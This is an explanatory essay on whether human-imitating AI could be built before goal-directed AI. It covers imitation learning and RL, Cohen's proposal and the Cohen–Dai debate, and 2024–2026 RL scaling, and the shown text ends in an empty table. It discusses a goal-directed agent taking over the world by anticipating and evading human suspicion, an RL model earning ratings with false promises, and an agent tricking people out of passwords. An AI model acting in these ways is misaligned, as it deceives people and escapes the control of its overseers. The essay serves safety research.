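# Whether human-imitating AI could come before goal-directed AI, and whether that order is safer

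## What are human-imitating and goal-directed AI, and who proposed building the first kind first?

Developers train a human-imitating AI to behave as some person or group of people would. A goal-directed AI selects actions for their expected effect on some outcome, whether or not any person would take those actions. Most large AI models of the 2020s mix the two, because developers first train them to predict human writing and then to score well on tasks. Some researchers think that human-imitating AI could become highly capable by itself, before anyone builds a dangerous goal-directed system, and that this order would be safer. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher later at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2019 that developers deliberately aim for this order.

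Interest in building human-imitating AI first comes from a worry about misspecified goals. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* calls this the Misspecified Goal Argument: a very intelligent system will be able to make long-term plans to reach its goals, and if those goals are even slightly wrong, it will work against people. Imitation seems to avoid this problem because nobody has to write down a goal for the system.

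### Learning from actions and learning from scores

Both kinds of training produce a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In imitation learning, developers collect records of what a demonstrator did and adjust the policy to make those actions more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries out its own actions, something gives them a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring actions more probable. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) distinguishes the two by what the human expert supplies, which is a demonstration in imitation learning and a judgement of the system's own behaviour in RL.

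Suppose a shop has thousands of old complaints on file, each with the reply an employee sent but no rating of how good that reply was. For cracked goods, employees offered a refund 70% of the time and a replacement 30% of the time. An imitation learning algorithm goes through the file and, for each complaint, slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the employee's reply more likely. If training goes well, the model will offer refunds for about 70% of complaints about cracked goods, and its replies will have the employees' tone and typos.

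Suppose the shop instead uses RL, with the customer's star rating as the reward. The model drafts replies, customers rate them, and training raises the probability of replies that earned five stars. A quick refund might earn five stars, but a promise that the money will arrive within the hour might too, if customers rate the reply before they check their bank account. No employee ever made that promise, so an imitation learner would have no examples of it to copy, whereas RL would reinforce it once the model happened to produce it. RL could also find a reply better than anything the employees wrote, which is a large part of why companies use it.

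With $s$ for the situation, $a$ for the action, $\pi$ for the policy and $R$ for the reward, the two training objectives are:

$$\text{imitation: maximize } \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{human records}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

$$\text{RL: maximize } \mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

The imitation formula uses actions taken by people, while the RL formula uses actions taken by the policy itself, and people influence it only through the reward, if at all. Researchers call the imitation formula behaviour cloning, and *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits it to Pomerleau's 1991 work.

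RL is a training method and goal-directedness is a property of the trained model, so the two don't always go together. A model trained on star ratings of single replies may do little or no planning. When the reward arrives only after hundreds of steps, training favours policies whose early actions set up later ones, which is much closer to pursuing a goal.

"Imitation learning" is also a broader term than "human imitation". *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that the term first covered only the mimicking of human behaviour, and defines it more broadly as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The agent can be a machine. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a common practice in which a student language model imitates a teacher model already trained with RL. The student gets no reward,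 but it copies behaviour that reward produced, so any safety that comes from copying people doesn't automatically carry over. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) lists inverse RL beside behaviour cloning as one of the two major classes of imitation learning, but inverse RL infers the reward function behind an expert's behaviour, and developers can then find the best policy for that reward. A system built that way is goal-directed in the sense used here, even though it began with human demonstrations.

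### How to measure the closeness of an imitation

The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If $P$ is the human's distribution over actions and $Q$ the imitator's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Santana gives an example with two outcomes for a robot's obstacle sensor, and the same numbers can be used for the kettle. The employees choose a refund with probability 0.7 and a replacement with probability 0.3. An imitator that chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. One that tosses a coin has a divergence of about 0.082, and a perfect copy has zero. These values are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms would give bits, and 0.082 nats is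 about 0.12 bits. Behaviour cloning reduces the divergence because it raises the average log-probability that the imitator gives to human actions, which falls short of its best possible value by exactly the KL divergence.

The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. Suppose an imitator insults the customer 1% of the time, which no employee ever does, and otherwise keeps the right 70:30 proportions. Its divergence in the order above is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, which is lower than that of the polite 60:40 imitator. If $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the imitator does something that has zero probability under the human distribution. Training normally uses the first order, so an imitator can have a low divergence and still occasionally do things no human would.

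### Pretraining and base models

Large language models start out as imitators. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, the algorithm takes a passage from a huge body of mostly human text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), and then raises the probability of the piece that actually came next. This is the behaviour-cloning rule, with the text so far as the situation and the next piece as the action. Sriraman and colleagues write that imitation learning has become the dominant way of understanding how language models learn, with the training text serving as expert demonstrations. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the letter about the kettle, it might produce a shop's reply, a second angry letter, or the comments under a forum post about kettles, depending on what usually follows such text.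 To get a reliable assistant, developers then train the model to imitate selected example replies, and commonly train it further with RL.

Imitation was common well before these models. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, pointed out that image-recognition systems copied human labellers, translation systems copied translators, and speech-recognition systems copied transcribers, although few people in the field thought of this work as imitation. Reinforcement learning and game-playing programs were the exceptions. Christiano expected that imitation might stop working as it was scaled up, and that developers would then replace it or add something to it, but he did not expect it to become dangerous.

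### Four things people call human imitation

The simplest human-imitating AI is a policy trained to copy recorded human actions. A person does a task, often by steering the machine remotely, while a computer records each situation and the action the person took in it. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, imitation learning is a core part of training today's large robot models, often combined with reinforcement learning. The range of situations in the recordings limits how well the policy works. In a situation unlike any recorded, the policy has to generalize, and the training objective doesn't determine how.

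A language model trained on text has far more data, but the data is a less exact record of how a person behaves. The text comes from millions of writers, so the model learns a mixture of people, and the prompt determines which part of the mixture it draws on. Text is also mostly finished work. A published proof seldom includes the failed attempts, and an email doesn't show how long its author hesitated before sending it. Recording people as they work at a keyboard would capture some of what finished text leaves out.

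Christiano suggested imitating a human who has AI assistants. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he considers the objection that people are bad at many tasks we would want machines to do, such as controlling a robot arm by hand. He answers that one AI could handle the basic motions while a human strings them together into a complex task. The pair then generates the training data for a second AI, which imitates the team. The team may be able to do things its human member can't, but how much more it can do depends on the assistants. The safety of the result also depends on them, because if they are goal-directed, part of what the second AI learns to copy is goal-directed too.

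Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as its owner would. The other three imitate behaviour from the outside, while an emulation copies the mechanism that produces it. An emulation should therefore behave like the person even in circumstances that nobody recorded. Some ideas fall in between, such as designing a neural network along the lines of the brain. In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, the 2019 post with his proposal, Cohen stressed that an artificial agent with a brain-inspired design would definitely not be safe by default.

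### From the copycat to Cohen's proposal

Christiano had already described the basic idea in *Against mimicry*, where he called it "copycat". A copycat agent predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. To make sense of what the user would do in a machine's position, he imagined the user operating the AI by remote control, with outputs in exactly the same format as the AI's. The idea is appealing because such an agent "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out an elaborate plot to take over the world unless the user would attempt one. Christiano still thought the idea was seriously flawed, because a machine that can't match a person exactly has to settle for an approximation, and the closest one may be useless. In a follow-up, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he had the human perform each task in a way that the machine could copy, while a second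 AI tried to tell the two apart. He stressed that nothing in this arrangement optimizes for effects on the outside world, and that all the optimization toward the task happens in the human's decisions.

Cohen's post is only a few paragraphs long and consists largely of questions. It asks whether people could set up a "singleton" (a single authority able to keep order in the whole world), or at least achieve global coordination and preventive policing, just by imitating humans on computers. His recipe is to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, and let them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes count as actions, and everything the computer presents between keystrokes counts as observation. Cohen adds that these can be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. In the discussion below the post, he explained that he pictured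 whole households so that the members could take turns at the computer, get time off and collaborate.

The learning step is Bayesian. It begins with a large set of candidate policies, one of which Cohen assumes to be the household's true policy, and gives each a starting probability. Every recorded action raises the probability of the policies that predicted it well and lowers the rest. After enough rounds, the developers keep the single most probable policy and freeze it, so it stops learning. The frozen policy takes less computation to run because the computer no longer has to track rival hypotheses. It could then run much faster than a person thinks, in very many copies. Cohen judged that with enough recorded rounds the result would be safe to run. He acknowledged that the exact version needs unlimited computation and that a real one would have to use approximations.

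In the comments, Cohen also worked out a version that never freezes for good. The system keeps estimating how much it would learn from seeing the humans choose the next action, measured as the KL divergence between its beliefs before and after. If the estimate is above some threshold, the system hands the decision to the real household. Otherwise, it acts as the household probably would. He named this version HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

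Companies have since begun to collect roughly this sort of data for commercial reasons. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models, arguing that agents for everyday computer tasks need "real examples of how people actually use them". Toohey (2026) reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that a petition against the tool gathered more than 1,500 signatures, and that the company let staff pause the logging for up to half an hour at a time or ask for an exemption. Later, in June, Meta was to pause the whole programme while it looked into security concerns, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*. It may be harder than Cohen's post suggests to recruit large numbers of households that are happy to be recorded.

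### The claims inside the proposal

Cohen's plan needs three things to be true, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The proposal to build human-imitating AI first depends on someone being able to build an imitation good enough for demanding work before someone else builds a goal-directed system capable of catastrophe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, explained at length in the comments why he doubted this.

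The imitation also has to be safe, and Cohen has developed this part of the case furthest. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. The argument concerns advanced imitators, which Cohen and Hutter expect to imitate people well, so it depends heavily on how closely real trained systems do so. It doesn't address whether imitators would arrive before goal-directed AI.

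Whoever builds human-imitating AI first also has to make good use of the lead. In 2019 Cohen imagined large numbers of copies doing jobs such as monitoring computers and people, writing code, hacking, making money and managing other copies. Asked how many it would take to prevent dangerous AI, he was "pretty sure" that seven billion would be enough, a figure he got by assigning one watcher to each person on Earth. He thought he might come to believe that a thousand would be enough, or ten if they earned enough to pay for rapid growth, but he wasn't ready to defend a number that low. In the same thread, David Krueger, another AI researcher, proposed a less forceful use, which was to have imitations of AI safety researchers solve the remaining problems. Cohen wrote that even with a working imitation, someone would still have to persuade every serious AI laboratory that running a superhuman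 goal-directed system is unconscionably dangerous, a task he called neither trivial nor hopeless.

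## Could a capable imitation of humans be built before a dangerous goal-directed agent?

Cohen and Dai argued about this at length in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*. Dai's doubts began with a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that perfect imitation would be very difficult. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky had written that it is harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar couldn't tell from those of Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than to build one that beats him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that imitated people exactly would need every human ability on top of its own. Yudkowsky feared a "dangerous delay" between the first dangerous AI and the first AI able to imitate people perfectly. Christiano replied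 that he totally agreed and that this was why his own plans didn't rely on perfect imitation.

Cohen didn't think the imitation had to be perfect either. He could imagine an imitator that was safe and fairly capable even if it didn't quite pass for human in conversation. Much of his disagreement with Dai is about how rough the imitation can be.

### Cohen's count of learning steps

Cohen's first answer to Dai was that the two learning problems look about equally hard. A reinforcement learner has to model the world, including the people in it, while an imitator has to model a household of people, including the picture of the world they act on. The reinforcement learner also has to plan, which takes computation and is especially hard against opponents who respond.

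He later made this argument using two idealized systems that nobody can run because they need unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by weighing every computable explanation of it, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI makes predictions in much the same way and uses them to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Suppose either system needs $h$ steps of experience to predict human behaviour, and AIXI needs $d$ more to learn how to take over the world. Solomonoff induction can imitate a person as soon as it can predict what a person would do, so the imitator is ready after $h$ steps, while the dangerous agent takes $h + d$.

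Suppose a careful team is building the imitator and a reckless team is building the agent, and let $f$ be the careful team's compute (its computing power) divided by the reckless team's. If the reckless team gets through one step a day and both start together, the careful team is ahead by

$$(h+d) - \frac{h}{f} \;=\; d + h\left(1 - \frac{1}{f}\right) \text{ days.}$$

Here are some made-up numbers, with $h$ = 100 throughout:

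| Extra steps to take over ($d$) | Careful team's compute | Imitator ready | Agent ready | Careful team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | same | day 100 | day 105 | 5 days |
| 5 | three times as much | day 33 | day 105 | 72 days |
| 50 | same | day 100 | day 150 | 50 days |
| 50 | three times as much | day 33 | day 150 | 117 days |
| 5 | 10% less | day 111 | day 105 | none (6 days behind) |

With equal compute, the careful team's lead is $d$. With three times the compute and $d$ = 5, about 67 of the 72 days of lead come from the extra compute. So if $d$ is small, the argument is mostly that a careful team will win if it has more computers. It could fall behind if it had 5% fewer than the other team.

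Cohen originally said that the plan's plausibility depended on $d$ being much smaller than $h$. When Dai asked why, Cohen answered that he had written the comment too quickly and the condition was wrong. The plan only needed $d$ to be greater than zero. A small $d$ hurts the careful team, because it leaves less time between the imitator and the agent.

A compute advantage can also go into running more copies. Cohen estimated that a team with $f$ times the compute could naively run about $f$ imitators at human level on some relevant tasks around the time the reckless team's agent took over. It could run far more if it stopped training first, because training takes much more compute than running the finished system. (How many copies would be enough to prevent a takeover is a separate problem.)

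I̶n̶ practice the step counts hide two difficulties.

This comparison depends on the same practical shortcuts working for both systems. When Dai asked how to build the imitator with real machine learning methods, Cohen said he didn't know, but that it would be "the same stuff the reckless team is doing" to make reinforcement learning powerful. Each step is also a round of experience, and extra compute doesn't make people produce data faster. If human data is the bottleneck, tripling the compute won't bring the imitator forward from day 100 to day 33. When another commenter asked whether the recordings would take an enormous amount of time, Cohen agreed, "although we could start now".

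### Dai's target-size argument

Dai first objected that, of all the programs training could produce, far fewer would imitate humans accurately enough to be safe than would reach human-level general intelligence. Finding a safe imitation should therefore take more compute, more research and more specialized data.

Dai argued that developers search for AI systems with crude methods, such as evolution or gradient descent (many small adjustments to a model's parameters, each slightly reducing its error). To get a general intelligence, the crude search only has to find a good learning algorithm, which doesn't require data about people. That algorithm then learns about people efficiently by itself. But to get a human imitation, he argued, the crude search has to produce the detailed model of a human directly.

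Cohen replied that Dai was comparing an untrained agent with a trained predictor. In Cohen's view, a fair comparison would match a general agent with a general predictor, or an agent that has learned about the world with a predictor that has learned about people. A crude search could first find a good general predictor, which could then learn about people efficiently. Cohen thought a predictor would, if anything, be easier to find than an agent, since mimicry is more common in nature than intelligence.

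I think this answers the two-stage version of the argument, but Dai then asked how developers would know that a predictor found by a huge, crude search would react to unfamiliar situations as a human would. Such a predictor might be too convoluted for anyone to understand. Cohen conceded that if people stirred an "algorithm soup" until prediction seemed to emerge, nobody should use the result, but he had been imagining a more deliberate design. Dai thought "algorithm soup" described well how image classification, language modelling and game playing had progressed. Cohen accepted that current methods were somewhat messy, but he worried less about predictors because training constrains their outputs more tightly than it constrains an agent's behaviour.

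This affects timing as well as safety, because the two teams no longer share the same $h$ if the careful team has to avoid messy methods and the reckless team doesn't. Dai asked whether the careful team would have extra safety problems to solve, and Cohen said it would if preventing inner planners (goal-pursuing processes that training produces by accident) required special measures.

### Human quirks

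An agent can model people in only as much detail as its task requires. Dai pointed out that an imitator has to predict whatever affects the behaviour of the person it imitates, including characteristic mistakes and an occasional image that triggers a memory and changes a decision. Nobody had a good way to make an imitator concentrate on values and strategic reasoning instead.

Cohen answered that an imitator only has to model people in the situations it will face. An imitator that checks videos for suspicious activity doesn't have to work out how the person it imitates would run a spy network. An agent choosing between plans has to consider how people would react to each one, including those it never carries out. He also expected an imitator of limited accuracy to make most of its errors on people's quirks, where errors do little harm because the task determines most of what a person does.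 Biases that everyone shares would matter more, but an agent trying to take over the world would have to learn those too.

He granted that Dai had probably identified a real effect, but thought it was small. The usual training objective gives Dai some support, because KL divergence measures a badly predicted typo in the same units as a badly predicted decision. An imitator can therefore use a lot of its capacity on typos if there are enough of them. How much this slows the imitator down is an empirical question, and neither of them estimated it.

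### How well a dangerous agent has to understand people

Dai's most serious objection, in my view, was that an agent might become dangerous while it still understood people only roughly. It would be bad at jobs that require a close understanding of people, but developers would be tempted to use it for other jobs, and it probably wouldn't need that understanding to kill everyone.

Cohen agreed that reinforcement learning needs far less intelligence and data than human imitation to master chess, and somewhat less to drive a car. But taking over the world seemed different to him, because an agent would have to anticipate how people would respond to its moves and what would make them suspicious. The agent and the human imitator would therefore both have to model "the smart part of the human", and he suggested that this might be the crux of the disagreement.

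Dai granted the point for the sake of argument, although he still saw a risk that an AI could find a way to kill everyone without it. He added that a safe imitator would also have to get human values right, whereas a dangerous agent would only need to know that people's values differ from its own and that they would probably oppose it. Cohen replied that moderate errors about values wouldn't be catastrophic in an imitator, since modelling a person as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error. His reply matters for timing as well as safety, because the more error an imitation can tolerate, the sooner someone can build a usable one.

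Suppose a good imitation still takes 100 steps, as in the earlier example, but an agent needs only 40 steps to understand people well enough, plus 5 to exploit them. With equal compute, the agent arrives on day 45, which is 55 days before the imitator. A careful team building the imitator with three times the compute would still finish about 12 days before the agent, but with twice the compute it would finish 5 days after. A positive $d$ therefore no longer guarantees that the imitator comes first, because the agent now needs 45 steps in total and the imitator needs 100.

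Dai also asked what the imitator could do once it was built. Suppose the imitator and AIXI can each model one human perfectly, and each tries to trick a particular person into giving up a password. AIXI can model that person directly and test different messages on the model. The imitator models its human trainer, who has only a rough idea of what the victim is like. Cohen agreed that AIXI would be much stronger at this and at most other tasks, but he thought the comparison was irrelevant because a careful team only needs human-level imitators before anyone else has an agent that can take over.

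The imitators may also fall short of human level in some ways. In the version of Cohen's plan where the system sometimes hands a decision back to the real household, the system may act so much faster than the household can follow that the household can read only part of the record before its turn, perhaps the last hundred actions. The system imitates people in that position, so it behaves like someone with amnesia who relies on notes. Cohen withdrew his suggestion that such imitators could learn new skills from a textbook. He thought they could still write code, especially if each action was a large chunk of a program and the work was well documented. Dai expected them to be worse programmers than people with ordinary memories.

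### Agents that pay for their own growth

Cohen's plan gives the careful team a head start in compute. Dai doubted that it would last, because plenty of valuable work doesn't require a detailed model of a human. The reckless team could probably build an agent for that work with less compute than the imitator needs, then sell its services to buy more computers. Cohen called this a good point and offered no counterargument.

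In the earlier case, $h$ is 100, $d$ is 5 and the careful team has three times the compute. If the reckless team has a profitable agent by day 20 and triples its compute that day, its remaining 85 steps take about 28 days, so the dangerous agent arrives on day 48 instead of day 105. The careful team's lead shrinks from 72 days to 15. The careful team could also sell something, but under Dai's assumptions it would have a product later than the reckless team.

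In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas*, a post from August 2019, Dai described a "search engine" model of AI development, in which a company funds research by selling AI services while keeping the underlying technology secret. He also wrote that human imitations were probably safer than agents, or easier to make safe, but would be at a competitive disadvantage because they could be faster and cheaper than humans but not smarter. He proposed combining them with oracles, systems that only answer questions or make predictions. An imitated human could ask an oracle what would happen if they took some action, and then decide whether to take it. When Dai suggested this in the comments, Cohen was happy to put another computer in the household for people to consult. Adding an oracle would narrow the gap in ability between imitations and agents, but the careful team would have to build both systems.

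Yudkowsky thought a careful team using imitation might overcome a twentyfold slowdown, but not a millionfold one, because nobody could get that far ahead of the other AI projects. Christiano was less hopeful and called even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". If he is right, the imitator has to be nearly as efficient as the agent, and Dai doubted that it could be.

### What happened in Go and other games

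Both sides could draw on the history of game-playing programs. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. According to Silver (2016), its developers first trained a network to imitate human experts by predicting their moves, which made learning fast and efficient. They then used reinforcement learning in games of self-play to redirect the network towards winning, "rather than maximizing predictive accuracy". The finished program combined its networks with a search through possible future moves.

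AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it started with only the rules, learned entirely by reinforcement learning, and won 100 games to 0 against the earlier program that had defeated a champion. Nautilus reported that it arrived 19 months after AlphaGo's victory and took three days to discover strategies that human players had never found.

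In Go, human data helped developers reach a champion-level program first, but that program already combined imitation with other methods. Within two years, developers no longer needed the human data. This fits Yudkowsky's Shuusaku example quite well, since AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without learning to play like any particular person, or like people in general.

Go is weaker evidence about a takeover, which nobody can practise millions of times from the same starting position. Go has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, and a computer can play as many practice games as time allows. An agent can master it without predicting people, so its $h$ is effectively zero, and Cohen had already conceded that agents come first in such cases.

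Dai's better example was multiplayer video games, where players have to anticipate one another. Reinforcement learning agents tended to reach human level in these games before human imitations did. Cohen replied that the training methods let an agent assume that other players will behave roughly as it does, so it can use its own policy to predict them with little extra learning. That advantage would disappear in a world where people think differently from the agent and are in different situations.

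Research on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked gives Cohen some support. In a summary of *Collaborating with humans without human data*, by DJ Strouse and colleagues, the AI researcher Rohin Shah explains that agents work better with people if they train with a model of a human player instead of copies of themselves. Developers have to collect human gameplay to build that model, so in this case they built an imitation of people in order to make a better agent. But the imitation only had to be good enough to train with, which is Dai's point about coarse models. Strouse and colleagues also tried to do without it by training an agent to cope with many different partners.

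### What each argument predicts

If Cohen is right, an AI that can outmanoeuvre people should already be able to predict them well. Developers should therefore be able to build useful human imitations before an agent capable of a takeover, though perhaps only slightly earlier if everyone has similar compute. An agent that consistently defeated human opposition in politics or business while the best imitations of people were still poor would be strong evidence against this view, but superhuman Go programs are not.

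If Dai's argument is right, strong agents will appear first in work that has clear scores and requires modeling few people, and their owners will use the income to build stronger agents. The first dangerous agent would then arrive while human imitations were still making mistakes in rare situations, and it might itself be quite bad at passing for human.

Dai and Cohen were both thinking mainly of imitators trained on recordings made for the purpose. Language models were soon trained on an enormous amount of existing text, which removed much of the cost Dai had in mind. But text leaves out much of what Cohen wanted to record.

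## Which kind of AI has come first so far?

Language models began as imitators, and developers added large amounts of goal-directed training only later. From 2020 to 2023, developers mostly improved their models by pretraining them on more text, with "a tiny bit of other training on top", according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In 2024 they turned to reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. By 2026 they were using it heavily to train agents for long programming jobs.

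In the early years, a small amount of extra training turned base models into assistants. The model first learned from example replies. Developers then asked people which of several replies to the same request they preferred, trained a second model to predict those preferences, and used its predictions as the reward. This is already reinforcement learning, and it favours replies that people like over replies that people would write. But it used very little computing power. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that until 2024 most language models got about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in all later training.

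### Rewards from automatic checkers

Around September 2024, developers found a way to get much more out of reinforcement learning. They gave models mathematics problems with known answers, or programming tasks with tests, and a program gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so people call them reasoning models. This training doesn't need people to write example reasoning for the model to copy or to read the reasoning it produces.

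A common algorithm for this, called GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares them. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out.

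Imitation came first largely because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes earns a reward, and a language model with random parameters produces gibberish. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, write that learning to reason in language from experience alone isn't yet practical, because there are too many possible outputs and an untrained model almost never succeeds. Developers therefore always start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, which has learned to imitate human text, whatever they think about safety. Go was different because even two random players produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could start from random play.

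### How much of the training is now reinforcement learning?

Epoch AI estimated that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get an equally good model for $20 million and $2 million. Later training would rise from 1% to 9% of the total cost, even though spending on it stayed the same. Epoch AI thought this was why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5.

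Developers then spent more on reinforcement learning (RL). Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that the laboratories are "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". Companies also pay for environments in which models practise, such as simulated software and sets of automatically marked tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over a year.

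The clearest figures come from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor used the same pretrained model as the previous version but scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining had. Cursor built a later agent, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and used 85% of the total compute for "additional training and RL". Some of that additional training may have been training to predict code, so reinforcement learning's share could be well below 85%.

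Cursor is unusual because it specializes in one kind of work and starts with someone else's base model. No comparable figure for the 2026 flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google seems to be public. The share has clearly risen from about 1% in the early years, but it could now be a modest fraction or more than half.

The answer also depends on whether training is measured in calculations or in money. In its estimates of what companies spend on research, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but at 5–20% in reinforcement learning, because the model is generating attempts much of the time. At the midpoints of those ranges, each calculation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. A company that divided its calculations equally between the two stages would spend two-thirds of the money on reinforcement learning.

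### The case that the skills come from pretraining

The amount of compute spent on each training stage doesn't show which stage a model's abilities come from. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works mainly on the risks of brain-like AI, argued in February 2026 that language models get their impressive capabilities "almost entirely from imitative learning". In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he acknowledged that this isn't obvious and cited three 2025 papers that play down the role of reinforcement learning.

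The first, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

The two models' ranking could reverse as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt. With 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving any given problem at least once. Now suppose that reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. That model scores 60% however many attempts it gets, so it does far better than the base model on the first attempt but much worse after 256.

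Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

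Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's working on the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

How to interpret these results depends heavily on what counts as a capability. A correct answer somewhere among a base model's 128 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is, until something makes the model reliable. On this view, the solutions come from pretraining, but reinforcement learning supplies most of what a user would notice. Byrnes's claim is more plausible for the solutions than for what users would notice.

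Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and tried to get the reliability without any training. Their method makes the base model favour whole answers to which it already assigns a high probability. If one answer is twice as probable as another, the method aims to produce it $2^4$, or 16, times as often. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions, usually keeps the more probable one, and repeats this ten times before moving to the next block. Lowering the "temperature", the usual way to make a model less random, makes it favour probable tokens (pieces of text) one at a time, which can lead it into an opening that has no good continuation.

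On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with Karan and Du's method and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a set of programming problems, the model scored 57.3% with their method and 53.7% after reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Their method generates about nine times as much text as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version with similar accuracy that is 7 to 40 times faster.

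But lowering the temperature alone had already raised the base model's score from 49.6% to 69.0%, about two-thirds of the way to 78.5%. Much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning in this experiment came from reducing randomness. The new method added 5.8 points beyond the gain from lowering the temperature.

In the third paper, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into a few types, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made it produce that kind of step. They then let the base model write, and used the reasoning model only to detect when each kind of step was due. Across four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the reasoning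 model's improvement over the base model while steering only 5–12% of the tokens. For models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, it recovered 11%.

So the base models could already take the individual steps, but the hybrid still relied on the trained model for their timing, which may be a large part of reasoning well. Yue and colleagues also found that copying a stronger model gave the student solutions its base model lacked. In Venhoff and colleagues' test, one model that had been through both kinds of training recovered only about 20%, so the 76% may not apply to commercial models that combine the two.

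### What the 2026 experiments changed

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that developers were using more and more reinforcement learning, so papers from before that increase might not stay relevant for long. Several later experiments partly support this objection.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried Karan and Du's method on harder problems, from a mathematics competition for strong American high school students called the AIME. It helped a little on MATH500 and gave no consistent gain on the AIME, where reinforcement learning roughly doubled the smaller model's score. These are some of the results, in per cent correct on a single attempt:

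| Experiment | Model and test | Base model, lower temperature | Karan and Du's method | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
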